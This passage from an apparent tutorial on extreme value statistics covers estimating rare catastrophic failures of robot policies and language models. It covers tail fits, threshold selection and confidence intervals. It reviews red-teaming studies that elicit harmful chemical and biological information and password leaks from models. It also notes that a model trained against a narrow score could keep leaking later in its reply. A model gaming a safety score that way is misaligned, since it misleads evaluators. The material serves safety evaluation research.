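If the shape parameter is zero, the probability of exceeding a level falls by the same factor each time the level rises by a fixed amount. Plotting the logarithm of that probability against the level therefore gives a straight line, which an evaluator can extend to extrapolate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this approach, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, to predict how language models will respond to far more prompts than anyone has tested. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful response. They convert it into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is −2.2 for a probability of 1 in 10,000, −1.5 for 1 in 100 and 0.4 for 1 in 2. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts with a score above ψ, the method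 assumes that for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

A least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test gives the slope a, which is negative, and the intercept b. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back always gives a probability between 0 and 1, so the extrapolation cannot produce impossible values like the costs above 1,000.

The line follows from the Gumbel distribution. If maxima have a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance that a maximum exceeds a high level x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). When x is large, this is very close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues show that the same slope holds for the individual scores, even if they are not Gumbel-distributed.

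It is harder to justify setting the shape to zero. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. They suggest that finding the most dangerous of n prompts is a similar kind of optimisation, so its results might follow a similar line. This analogy is a reason to try the method on their scores, but it does not carry over to episode costs.

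In the running example, the line would badly underestimate the risk. If the ten highest costs lay exactly on the fitted curve with a shape of 0.2, a straight line through them would put the return period for costs above 500 at about 76,000 episodes, four times the curve's estimate. With a positive shape, the true graph flattens as the cost rises, while the line keeps falling at the same rate. With a negative shape, the line would overestimate the risk.

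The line is most useful when there are few extreme observations and good reason to expect a shape near zero, perhaps after a transformation like the one above. Using it avoids estimating the shape, which is the most uncertain part of a tail fit. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through only ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test, and that the test may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line holds. The generalized Pareto distribution is safer for episode costs, where the shape is unknown, because it includes the straight line as a special case.

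### Tail fits compared with sample averages

The 2019 study by Troop and colleagues was an early test of whether fitting the tail estimates CVaR better than averaging the worst observations. It used the multi-armed bandit, a basic form of reinforcement learning in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several options with unknown costs. To choose the option with the least catastrophic risk, the agent has to estimate each option's CVaR from the costs it has seen.

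They first tested the estimates on one option at a time. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 5,000 independent costs from a known distribution and updated two estimates of CVaR at 0.001 after every cost. The sample average relied on very little data, because the worst thousandth of 5,000 costs is only five costs. For the tail fit, an automatic procedure chose the threshold from 50 candidates. The costs came from generalized Pareto, lognormal and Weibull distributions, and the tail model is exactly right only for the generalized Pareto.

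In most cases, the tail fit had larger errors than the sample average early in the run and smaller ones later. For part of the run, it was closer than the sample average in most runs but still had a higher root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Troop and colleagues infer that the tail fit was often closer but occasionally made very large errors. A likely cause is the factor 1/(1 − ξ) in the formula for CVaR, where ξ is the shape. This factor is 1.25 for a shape of 0.2 but 10 for a shape of 0.9, so a poor early estimate of the shape could greatly inflate the result. They had already limited this inflation by rejecting any threshold that gave a shape above 0.9.

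The same pattern appeared when agents had to choose between five options. The agent that used sample averages picked the least risky option more often at first, but the agent that used tail fits later overtook it.

Troop and colleagues (2021) derived corrections for two sources of bias in fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail. The true tail does not follow that distribution exactly, and this mismatch also distorts the estimates of its scale and shape. They tested the corrected fit on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with samples of 5,000 to 50,000 observations. It had the lowest root-mean-square error for CVaR at 0.002 in every case except a few with 5,000 observations. The uncorrected fit did worst on distributions whose tails approach the generalized Pareto form slowly. On some distributions, the sample average had less bias than either fit but varied more from sample to sample.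 The study covered only heavy-tailed distributions, so it does not show that a tail fit is better for a cost with a light or bounded tail.

More recent work uses the tail fit in training as well as testing. Davar and colleagues used it to estimate how small changes to a policy affect its CVaR, but their method needed a separate calculation for each of the policy's parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed this requirement, so the method works with neural networks. Their policies traded a share to offset the losses from an option that pays out if the share price rises far enough. They trained one policy to minimise the sample average of the worst thousandth of losses and another to minimise the tail-fit estimate.

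On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the policy trained with sample averages and the one trained with tail fits had the same mean loss and similar high losses. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme thousandth of option payouts, the policy trained with sample averages had a mean loss of 17.5 and a highest loss of 114, compared with 10.0 and 84 for the one trained with tail fits. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that these results apply only to extreme market movements and do not show an equal reduction in overall risk.

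Their training used the tail fit only when a statistical test did not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at some threshold, and otherwise used the sample average. As they point out, failing to reject the distribution does not prove that the tail follows it. With few excesses, a test may not detect even a serious mismatch.

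## Choosing the threshold and putting error bars on the return period

The estimate that the robot destroys its electronics once in 18,800 episodes depends on a threshold of 60, which the evaluator had to choose, and a shape of 0.2, estimated from only 100 excesses. A different threshold would have given a different fit. Even with the right threshold, another test of 2,000 episodes would have given a different shape.

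### Too low or too high

A low threshold biases the fitted shape because many of the excesses come from ordinary episodes, while a high one leaves too few excesses for a precise estimate.

In large samples, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. With 100 excesses and a shape of 0.2, this is 0.12. If the fitted curve is right, raising the threshold from 60 to 120 would leave about 19 excesses and increase the standard error to 0.28, at which point the evaluator could hardly tell a bounded tail from a very heavy one.

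More data reduces the standard error but not the bias. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to ten million values from the upper tail of a normal distribution, which has a limiting shape of zero. The fitted shape was −0.12 with the threshold at the 0.9 quantile and still −0.09 at the 0.99 quantile. The fitted curves still matched the true quantiles well up to the level that about one excess in 10,000 surpasses, so this bias mainly harms long extrapolations.

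### Reading the threshold from a plot

The oldest aids to choosing a threshold are graphs. If excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape below 1, the mean excess over any higher threshold v is:

e(v) = (σ + ξ(v − u)) ÷ (1 − ξ)

The mean excess is a straight line when plotted against the threshold v. In the running example, it should be 37.5 at a threshold of 60 and 52.5 at 120. The line would be flat for an exponential tail and would slope downward for a bounded tail. The evaluator plots the average excess in the data against the threshold and picks the lowest threshold above which the points look straight.

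The right-hand end of the plot matters most but averages very few values. Belzile and Davison drew such a plot for 3,311 days of summer rainfall in Padua. It seemed to settle only near 50 millimetres, and a threshold there would leave about 40 days to fit. An automated version, which fits a weighted straight line, chose the lowest candidate threshold, 13.6 millimetres, even though its line passed below every point above 40 millimetres.

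A parameter-stability plot shows the fitted shape parameter at each threshold, with a confidence interval. Once the threshold is high enough, the shape should stop changing, so the evaluator picks the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees with those at all higher ones. However, estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so they tend to agree whether or not the model fits.

Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2024), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, show that stability plots can mislead. They simulated 1,000 values from a distribution whose tail was exactly generalized Pareto above 1.0, yet on the stability plot any threshold above 0.3 seemed acceptable. They also plotted 154 flood peaks from the River Nidd in England, a dataset known to be difficult. The estimated tail changed from very heavy at low thresholds, with a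 shape near 0.5, to bounded at high ones, with a shape near −0.5.

### Testing the fit at each threshold

A more formal approach is to test the fit at a series of rising thresholds and use the lowest one that passes. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the model were right. A low threshold can pass by luck if the rule is to stop at the first p-value above 0.05.

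Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, use a rule called ForwardStop, which takes all the p-values so far into account. If p₁ to pₖ are the p-values at the k lowest thresholds, the rule rejects all k of them when:

−(1/k) × Σ ln(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 0.05, summing over i from 1 to k

ForwardStop uses the largest k that meets this condition. Suppose the p-values are 0.01, 0.06, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.60. The simple rule would stop at the second threshold. ForwardStop's running averages are 0.010, 0.036, 0.031, 0.031, 0.127 and 0.258, so it rejects the first four thresholds and chooses the fifth.

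Bader and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which the 34th of 50 thresholds was the first correct one. ForwardStop rejected a median of 33 thresholds, the correct number, while the simple rule rejected 29. ForwardStop's return levels were also less biased, and their intervals contained the true values more often.

Another advantage of ForwardStop is that it can reject every threshold when none fits acceptably. It rejected them all at 348 of 720 rainfall stations in the western United States, while the simple rule did so at only 63. An evaluator who finds no acceptable threshold should go back to counting failures or choose a different severity score.

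Belzile and Davison point out that ForwardStop's guarantee requires independent p-values. The p-values here are dependent because the test at each threshold reuses the data above it, although the resulting error seems to be small. They also warn that the test needs adjusting for rounded data, which would include whole-number episode costs.

A bigger concern is that a short test will miss many bad fits. Bader and colleagues used the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails and was usually the most powerful of the four they compared. With 100 excesses, as in the running example, it detected a lognormal distribution only 28% of the time. When half the excesses came from a tail with shape 0 and half from one with shape 0.4, it detected the mixture only 10% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A policy that fails in two different ways could easily produce such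 a mixture.

### Minimising the expected misfit

Murphy and colleagues instead choose the threshold that gives the smallest average misfit. Their method uses the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement. At each candidate threshold, the computer:

1. draws a new sample of the same size from the excesses;
2. fits a generalized Pareto distribution to it;
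3. compares the fitted quantiles with the sample's own quantiles at 500 evenly spaced probabilities and averages the absolute differences;
4. repeats all this 100 times and averages the results.

The average is large when the threshold is too low, because the curve has the wrong form, and when it is too high, because small samples scatter widely around any curve. The method therefore balances bias against variance without anyone having to judge a plot.

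In three simulated cases with a true threshold of 1.0, the new method located the threshold more accurately than two earlier automated methods. Its typical error was 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.22 to 0.54 for the others. Wadsworth's 2016 method looks for the point at which successive shape estimates start to behave like random noise. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan's 2017 method picks the threshold that best predicts large values left out of the fit.

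Those three cases had a sudden jump in the distribution at the true threshold, which made the threshold easier to find. In a fourth case without a jump, the new method's error was 0.53, hardly better than Northrop's 0.54. The new method still extrapolated more accurately. Its typical error in estimating the level that one value in 100,000 exceeds, from samples of 1,000, was 3.0, compared with 4.5 for Wadsworth's method and 5.6 for Northrop's.

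Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods for choosing a threshold. They think it is unrealistic to compare methods on distributions where the tail joins the rest sharply. In most real data the tail begins gradually, so there is no correct threshold to find. In their own simulations, no method was best across all the distributions, and many returned the lowest threshold available.

On the Padua rainfall data, 14 methods that fit the generalized Pareto distribution chose thresholds from 14 to 53 millimetres, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. Even a spread this small in the level can mean a large spread in the return period. In the running example, raising the cost level by a similar proportion, from 430 to 500, nearly doubles the return period, from 10,000 episodes to 18,800.

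### Sensitivity to the shape

The estimated return period depends heavily on the shape. The middle column below keeps the scale at 30 and changes only the shape:

| Shape | Return period with scale fixed at 30 | Return period with mean excess fixed at 37.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 million episodes | 2.5 million episodes |
| 0.2 | 18,800 episodes | 18,800 episodes |
| 0.4 | 2,500 episodes | 4,600 episodes |

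The shape estimate has a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with all three shapes. At 500 episodes a day, the middle column ranges from one destroyed robot about every 250 years to one every five days.

That column exaggerates the uncertainty, because the scale would not stay at 30 if the shape changed. The mean excess, σ/(1 − ξ), can be estimated fairly well from 100 excesses, so a fit with a heavier tail needs a smaller scale to match it. With the mean excess fixed at 37.5, the scale falls from 37.5 at a shape of 0 to 22.5 at a shape of 0.4. The return periods in the last column are closer together but still differ by a factor of more than 500.

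Errors in the shape and scale estimates are negatively correlated for the same reason. A sample that happens to contain a few unusually large excesses raises the estimated shape and lowers the estimated scale. In large samples the correlation is −1/√(2(1 + ξ)), or −0.65 here. The error bars have to account for this correlation.

### The delta method

The delta method is the quickest way to calculate an interval. It treats the quantity of interest as a straight-line function of the estimates near their fitted values. Return periods are very skewed, so it is better to work with the logarithm:

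ln(return period) = −ln ζ + (1/ξ) × ln(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)

At the fitted values, this logarithm is 9.84. It falls by 15.6 for each unit increase in the shape and by 0.124 for each unit increase in the scale. The standard errors are 0.12 for the shape and 4.65 for the scale. Shifting the shape by one standard error changes the return period by a factor of 6.5, and shifting the scale by one standard error changes it by a factor of 1.8.

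The variance of the logarithm has contributions from the shape, the scale, the correlation between them, and the fraction ζ of episodes above the threshold, in that order:

3.501 + 0.334 − 1.395 + 0.010 = 2.450

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 1.56. A 95% interval for the natural log of the return period is 9.84 ± 1.96 × 1.56, or roughly 900 to 400,000 episodes. Ignoring the correlation would widen the interval to between 400 and 880,000 episodes. The one-sided 95% lower limit, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, is about 1,400 episodes.

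The straight-line approximation is crude when the shape is so uncertain. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026) warns that it can fail with few excesses or a shape near zero, and uses it only because the study has more than 20,000 excesses. According to *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019), the method can even give contradictory results, with the lower limit for a rarer return level falling below the lower limit for a more common one.

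The answer also depends on which quantity the evaluator approximates as linear. If the evaluator instead calculates delta intervals for return levels and finds the longest return period whose level has an upper limit of 500, the result is about 4,500 episodes. This is three times the limit from the logarithm, with the same data and fit.

The upper limit of a delta-method interval is unreliable. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, tested intervals for levels beyond the range of the data, using the 20 to 60 largest of 1,800 values. The delta method's upper limits were too low about 30% of the time, when they should have been too low only 5% of the time. Taking the logarithm of the level first reduced this only to 20–30%. An upper limit on cost that is too low makes a policy look safer than it is. Belzile and Davison conclude that nobody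 should use delta intervals for such quantities.

### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood avoids the straight-line approximation. For each possible return period, it finds the combination of scale and shape that best fits the excesses while still producing that return period. The 95% interval consists of the return periods whose best fit has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the overall maximum. For a one-sided 95% limit, the allowed drop is 1.35.

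This interval can be asymmetric, and it gives equivalent answers for return periods, their logarithms and return levels. In the running example, if the 100 excesses were spread exactly as the fitted curve predicts, the interval would extend from about 1,900 to 1.9 million episodes, with a one-sided lower limit of about 2,500. The upper end is almost five times that of the delta interval, because a shape near zero would make catastrophic episodes extremely rare.

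The interval for a return level can be asymmetric in the same way. Using rainfall records from the Venezuelan coast up to 1998, the earlier Belzile and Davison study estimated the median of the highest daily rainfall in 50 years at 148 millimetres. The profile interval ran from 109 to 247 millimetres, extending more than twice as far above the estimate as below it.

Profile likelihood is also not fully reliable with few excesses. In the same simulations, its two-sided intervals usually had good coverage, but in some cases its upper limits on cost were too low more than twice as often as they should have been, because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape parameter in small samples. Belzile and Davison recommend a corrected version when there are more than about 50 excesses. With 60 excesses, the correction widened the intervals by about 25%.

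The log-scale delta limit of 1,400 is therefore a defensible choice for the running example, despite the method's poor reputation. It is lower than the profile limit of 2,500, which partly allows for the underestimated shape parameter.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the interval by simulation instead of deriving it from theory. The parametric version draws 100 excesses from the fitted distribution, refits the scale and shape, and calculates a new return period. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the return periods form the interval. To include the uncertainty in ζ, the number of excesses can vary between repetitions. The non-parametric version resamples the observed excesses instead of drawing from the fitted distribution.

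Statisticians disagree about how well the bootstrap works. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as generally reliable but notes that its upper limits on extreme values may be too low, and favors profile likelihood. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* reports poor coverage. Murphy and colleagues prefer the parametric bootstrap when there are few excesses, because profile likelihood relies on large-sample theory, though they found that the two methods gave very similar intervals for the shape parameter.

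A further advantage of the bootstrap is that it can repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of threshold.

### When the threshold is also an estimate

All the intervals so far assume that the threshold of 60 was fixed in advance. If the evaluator chose it by looking at the data, a different test might have led to a different threshold, and the interval should include that uncertainty.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much this matters. They drew 500 samples of 1,000 values from their case with no jump, chose a threshold for each with their own method, and calculated 95% intervals for levels far out in the tail. They then repeated the exercise with samples of 2,000 from a normal distribution. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true level:

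| Data and level | Threshold treated as known | Double bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| No jump, exceeded once in 1,000 | 83% | 95% |
| No jump, exceeded once in 10,000 | 80% | 95% |
| No jump, exceeded once in 100,000 | 79% | 94% |
| Normal, exceeded once in 2,000 | 75% | 87% |
| Normal, exceeded once in 20,000 | 62% | 81% |
| Normal, exceeded once in 200,000 | 51% | 76% |

Intervals computed as if the threshold were known failed to contain the true value about four times as often as they should have in the first case, and up to ten times as often for the normal distribution.

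The double bootstrap in the last column first resamples the complete dataset 200 times, including the values below the threshold, and chooses a new threshold for each resample. It then fits a tail above each of those thresholds, simulates 200 sets of excesses from that fit, and refits the tail to each set. The limits come from all 40,000 refits.

In the first case, this brought coverage almost exactly to 95% and widened the intervals by 48–62%. It helped less with the normal distribution, whose tail approaches the generalized Pareto form so slowly that every usable threshold leaves some bias. Resampling measures how much an estimate varies, but it cannot detect this bias because all the resamples share it.

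The running example's catastrophic level has an estimated return period of about nine times the length of the test, similar to the second and fifth rows. If threshold uncertainty increased the distance from the estimate to the lower limit by 50% on the log scale, the limit would fall from 1,400 episodes to about 400. Murphy and colleagues measured the widening for return levels, so it may not carry over exactly to return periods. Still, an evaluator who tried several thresholds before choosing 60 cannot honestly report 1,400 as the lower limit without running the double bootstrap.

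The simplest precaution is to fix the threshold, or the rule for choosing it, before the test. The evaluator can then repeat the fit at several other thresholds and report how much the lower limit on the return period changes.

### The lower limit as the safety claim

With the threshold fixed in advance, and assuming the tail model holds, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the return period is at least 1,400 episodes. This is about twice the lower bound of 670 obtained by counting failures. For a robot that runs 500 episodes a day, the lower bound on the average time between losses rises from 32 hours to about 67 hours.

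A safety claim should rest on the lower limit because overestimating the return period is worse than underestimating it. An owner who plans for 1,400 episodes when the true return period is 400,000 is too careful, but one who plans for 18,800 when it is 1,400 loses robots 13 times as often as expected. The point estimate will be too high in roughly half of all tests, and probably in more than half when the fit underestimates the shape.

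In December 1999, about 911 millimetres of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan state of Vargas, and the resulting landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. According to a 2020 study by Belzile and Davison, a model fitted to the annual maxima up to 1998 implied a return period of about 18 million years for such rainfall. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates.

The lower limit of 1,400 is also a weaker kind of bound than the 670 from counting, because it holds only if a single generalized Pareto curve describes costs from 60 up to 500. If the test happened to miss a separate failure mode that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, the bound of 1,400 would be false but the bound of 670 would still be true.

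An evaluator should decide in advance which of the two limits will count. Someone who calculates both and reports the larger could be wrong up to 10% of the time, even when the assumptions hold. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to at most 5% by calculating each limit at 97.5% confidence, which lowers the limits to about 540 episodes from counting and 900 from the tail fit. Reporting both limits, each with its assumptions, lets the owner see how much of the claim depends on the model.

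## Failure modes the test never saw

The fitted curve is reliable for costs above 500 only if episodes that costly are more extreme versions of the test episodes. They may instead belong to a different failure mode, a distinct way of going wrong with its own frequency and severity. In that case, the common failures may provide no information about the rare ones, which is the main objection to extrapolating a tail.

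*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives an example from civil engineering. Materials usually stretch in proportion to the load up to their elastic limit, but not beyond it. An engineer who measured only light loads and extended the straight line would wrongly predict how far the material stretches under heavy ones, however precise the measurements.

### A mode that occurs once in 5,000 episodes

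Suppose in one layout out of 5,000, the patches of radiation form a ring around the robot's starting point. In that layout, the policy keeps driving around the ring and incurs a cost of 800. The chance that a test of 2,000 new layouts includes no ring is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or 67%.

If the test includes no ring, the evaluator gets the same 100 excesses and the same fit as before, and so estimates a return period of 18,800 episodes. But the true probability of a cost above 500 is now 0.000053 + 0.0002 = 0.000253, which gives a return period of about 3,950 episodes. At 500 episodes a day, the robot destroys its electronics every eight days on average, instead of the estimated 38. The rings add only 0.16 to the mean cost, so the evaluator can't detect the problem from the mean.

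The bound from counting still holds because it covers all failure modes together. Its upper limit on the failure probability was 0.0015, and the true value is about a sixth of that. The tail fit's lower limit of 1,400 episodes is also correct here, but only because it was so far below the estimate.

The fit goes wrong because the two modes dominate at different costs:

| Episode cost above | Probability from ordinary layouts | Probability from rings | Rings' share of exceedances |
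|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.00185 | 0.0002 | 10% |
| 300 | 0.00042 | 0.0002 | 32% |
| 500 | 0.000053 | 0.0002 | 79% |

Almost all exceedances of the threshold of 60 come from ordinary layouts, so the fitted curve describes those layouts, but four out of five exceedances of the catastrophic level come from rings. A goodness-of-fit test on the 100 excesses would not detect this mismatch, because the curve fits them well.

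The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem does not help here, because it only describes what happens as the threshold rises. Rings outnumber ordinary layouts only above a cost of about 363, and a test of 2,000 episodes would contain, on average, 0.8 episodes above that cost. The limiting behavior can also be more complicated when one component is very rare. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (2021) studies a light-tailed distribution mixed with a heavy-tailed one whose share shrinks as the sample grows. In one borderline case, the limiting distribution of the maximum lies outside the extreme value family.

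The test has a 27% chance of including exactly one ring, which would add an excess of 740 to the 100 other excesses. With the moment formulas given earlier, the shape then rises from 0.2 to 0.36 and the estimated return period falls from 18,800 episodes to about 3,700. The new estimate is close to the truth, but partly by luck, because a single smooth curve is fitted to two unrelated modes. Estimates for policies with the same true risk can therefore differ by a factor of five, depending on whether the test included a layout that occurs once in 5,000 episodes.

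### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

Jones and colleagues provide some of the most encouraging evidence that extrapolation works in practice. They studied how likely a language model was to give harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the behaviour, and then extrapolated with the straight-line method described earlier.

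The study generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900.

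If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average for the mean error to reach 1.7.

Underestimating the tail is more dangerous than overestimating it. The tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level, when that fraction was so small that fewer than one such query would be expected in the test set. This is the closest equivalent to estimating how often an episode costs more than 500. The forecasts were off by an average of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, compared with 3.7 orders of magnitude for the simpler method.

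However, for each substance, one language model wrote all the queries from one set of instructions, and the test and deployment queries were random parts of the same collection. The experiment therefore shows that rare queries can resemble common ones closely enough for extrapolation to work, but not what happens when deployment includes a kind of query that the test lacks. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study shifts between test and deployment queries.

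### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the errors of this straight-line forecast. Suppose that the evaluator tests M tasks and wants to forecast the highest score among N deployment tasks, where a task is a prompt or a layout. The error splits into three terms, plus a remainder that is small for tails close to exponential:

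forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − missed-component term

The rank term is noise from not knowing how rare each test score is. The method assumes that a fraction 1/(M + 1) of tasks exceed the highest of M scores, but the true fraction varies from test to test. The highest score is usually rarer than this assumes, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. For an exponential tail with a scale of 30, a line through the ten highest costs would overestimate the worst deployment cost by about 24 on average if deployment were ten times as long as the test, and by about 46 if it were 100 times as long. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates.

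The curvature term is the error described earlier. It makes a straight-line forecast too low when the tail is heavier than exponential and too high when the tail is lighter. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution can reduce this error.

The missed-component term, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, is the extra height of the worst deployment score when it comes from a rare kind of task that the test did not include. It can only make the forecast too low. If that kind of task makes up a fraction ε of all tasks, the chance that it is absent from the test but present in deployment is:

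(1 − ε)^M × (1 − (1 − ε)^N)

If a failure mode occurs with probability ε = 1/5,000 per episode, there is a 64% chance that 2,000 test episodes miss it and that it then occurs in a robot's first 15,000 episodes, or one month of operation. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto fit does not reduce this probability. More flexible curves do not help either, because a curve fitted to ordinary layouts contains no information about rings.

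### Eleven models on toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They took 85,601 prompts that the dataset marks as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. They did this for 11 models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

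With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for each of the 11 models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

These figures are the worst across several deployment sizes, and the ten highest of 44 scores are hardly an extreme tail. The figures also don't separate the error caused by missed kinds of prompt from the error caused by curvature. In a separate analysis of one Qwen3 model, forecasts of a similar score were too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. Forecasts of response length and toxicity were too high on average at every size tested. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these scores approach an upper limit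 that the fitted line exceeds, although their further checks were inconclusive.

### Training the policy to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the policy instead of the forecast. In their main reinforcement learning experiment, an agent has ten moves to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Most layouts have no traps, but 0.15% are full of them. The risk score is the agent's regret, meaning how far its expected return falls short of the best possible on that layout.

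The experiment is designed so that the test will usually miss the dangerous "trap" layouts. A test of 96 layouts has an 86% chance of containing no traps, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Forecastability training starts with a trained policy and a large set of layouts. At each step, it randomly splits the layouts into a small test set and a large deployment set, uses the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and measures the error. It then adjusts the policy to reduce that error. A score contributes to the update only when its contribution would lower that score, which discourages the policy from becoming predictable by becoming worse.

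They compared this with simply training the policy further to maximise its return. They also tried calibration, which corrects the forecasts with a straight-line formula learned from the training layouts. The results on new layouts, relative to the original policy, were:

| Method | Squared forecast error divided by | The same, with calibration | Average return | Worst regret divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
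| Calibration only | – | 6 | Unchanged | – |
| Return maximisation | 15 | 26 | +18% | 2.6 |
| Forecastability training | 14 | 52 | +27% | 3.5 |

Forecastability training had an advantage over ordinary training only after calibration. Without it, ordinary training made the forecast just as accurate, presumably because a policy that handles traps well has no separate mode for the forecast to miss. The advantage was clearer in a language-model experiment in which users try to extract a secret password and 0.32% of prompts are especially effective attacks. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to stop leaking the password reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

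The method can also make a model easier to forecast but less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the rule about lowering scores in an early version of the password experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first word-piece of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model in each of three groups. The original models leaked the password in 388 replies, while the models trained with either method leaked it in none.

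However, after the first training runs on the toxic prompts, the models answered most ordinary prompts with strings of asterisks, because the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied at the wrong point in the response. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence for the method. With a gentler version, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2.

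An evaluator can rarely calculate regret exactly for a robot. When Schwarzer and Niekum estimated each layout's score from a single episode, the forecast improved but the average return fell from 0.76 to 0.16. With 16 episodes per layout, both the forecast and the average return improved.

The main limitation is that the training layouts included the rare kind. At a rate of 0.15%, the roughly 40,000 layouts used for each policy would have contained about 60 full of traps. The method can therefore help someone who has a large collection of layouts and will later need forecasts from small tests. It does not protect against a failure mode that is missing from both the small test and the training collection.

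### When deployment differs from the test

In the ring example, the test and deployment draw layouts from the same distribution, so the test misses severe violations only by chance. If deployment includes conditions that the test does not, a longer test will not help, and even the counting bound can fail.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies this problem with simulated diabetes patients. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals, and patients differed in metabolic traits that the policies could not observe. Across eight algorithms, three kinds of diabetes treatment and three age groups, policies that met their safety constraints on the training patients often violated them on new ones. A filter that predicted each patient's blood glucose and discouraged dangerous recommendations recovered much of the lost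 safety. For the better algorithms, it increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%.

One way to allow for changed conditions is to bound their effect. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the inequality:

P(violation after the change) ≤ α + Lδ

Here α is the violation probability before the change, δ is the size of the change and L is the sensitivity of violations to it. The inequality assumes that a small change in conditions has only a small effect on costs and on how the environment responds to actions. That assumption can fail, for example when moving two pillars slightly closer together closes a gap the robot needs to get through.

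This bound is also rarely useful for rare events, because it adds Lδ to the probability instead of multiplying the probability by a factor. If α is 0.000053, as in the original fit, and Lδ is just 0.001, the guaranteed return period falls from 18,800 episodes to 950. Estimating L accurately enough would be at least as hard as estimating the rare probability.

Showing that test and deployment conditions are similar overall does not solve the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures of difference and still have very different extremes if the deployment is large enough. The rings are an example, affecting only 0.02% of episodes.

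A more useful assumption is a limit on how much more common severe episodes become in deployment. If every cost above 60 is at most three times as likely in deployment as in the test, the return period for costs above 500 is at least a third as long as in the test. The lower limit from the tail fit would fall from 1,400 episodes to about 470, and the lower limit from counting would fall from 668 to about 220. The factor of three has to come from knowledge of the deployment site, because the test data can't be used to estimate it.

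The most direct solution is to take test conditions from deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) builds tests for new language models from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but most of its experiments left out business customers, temporary chats and traffic from other companies' software. Its estimates therefore best represent the users who were included.

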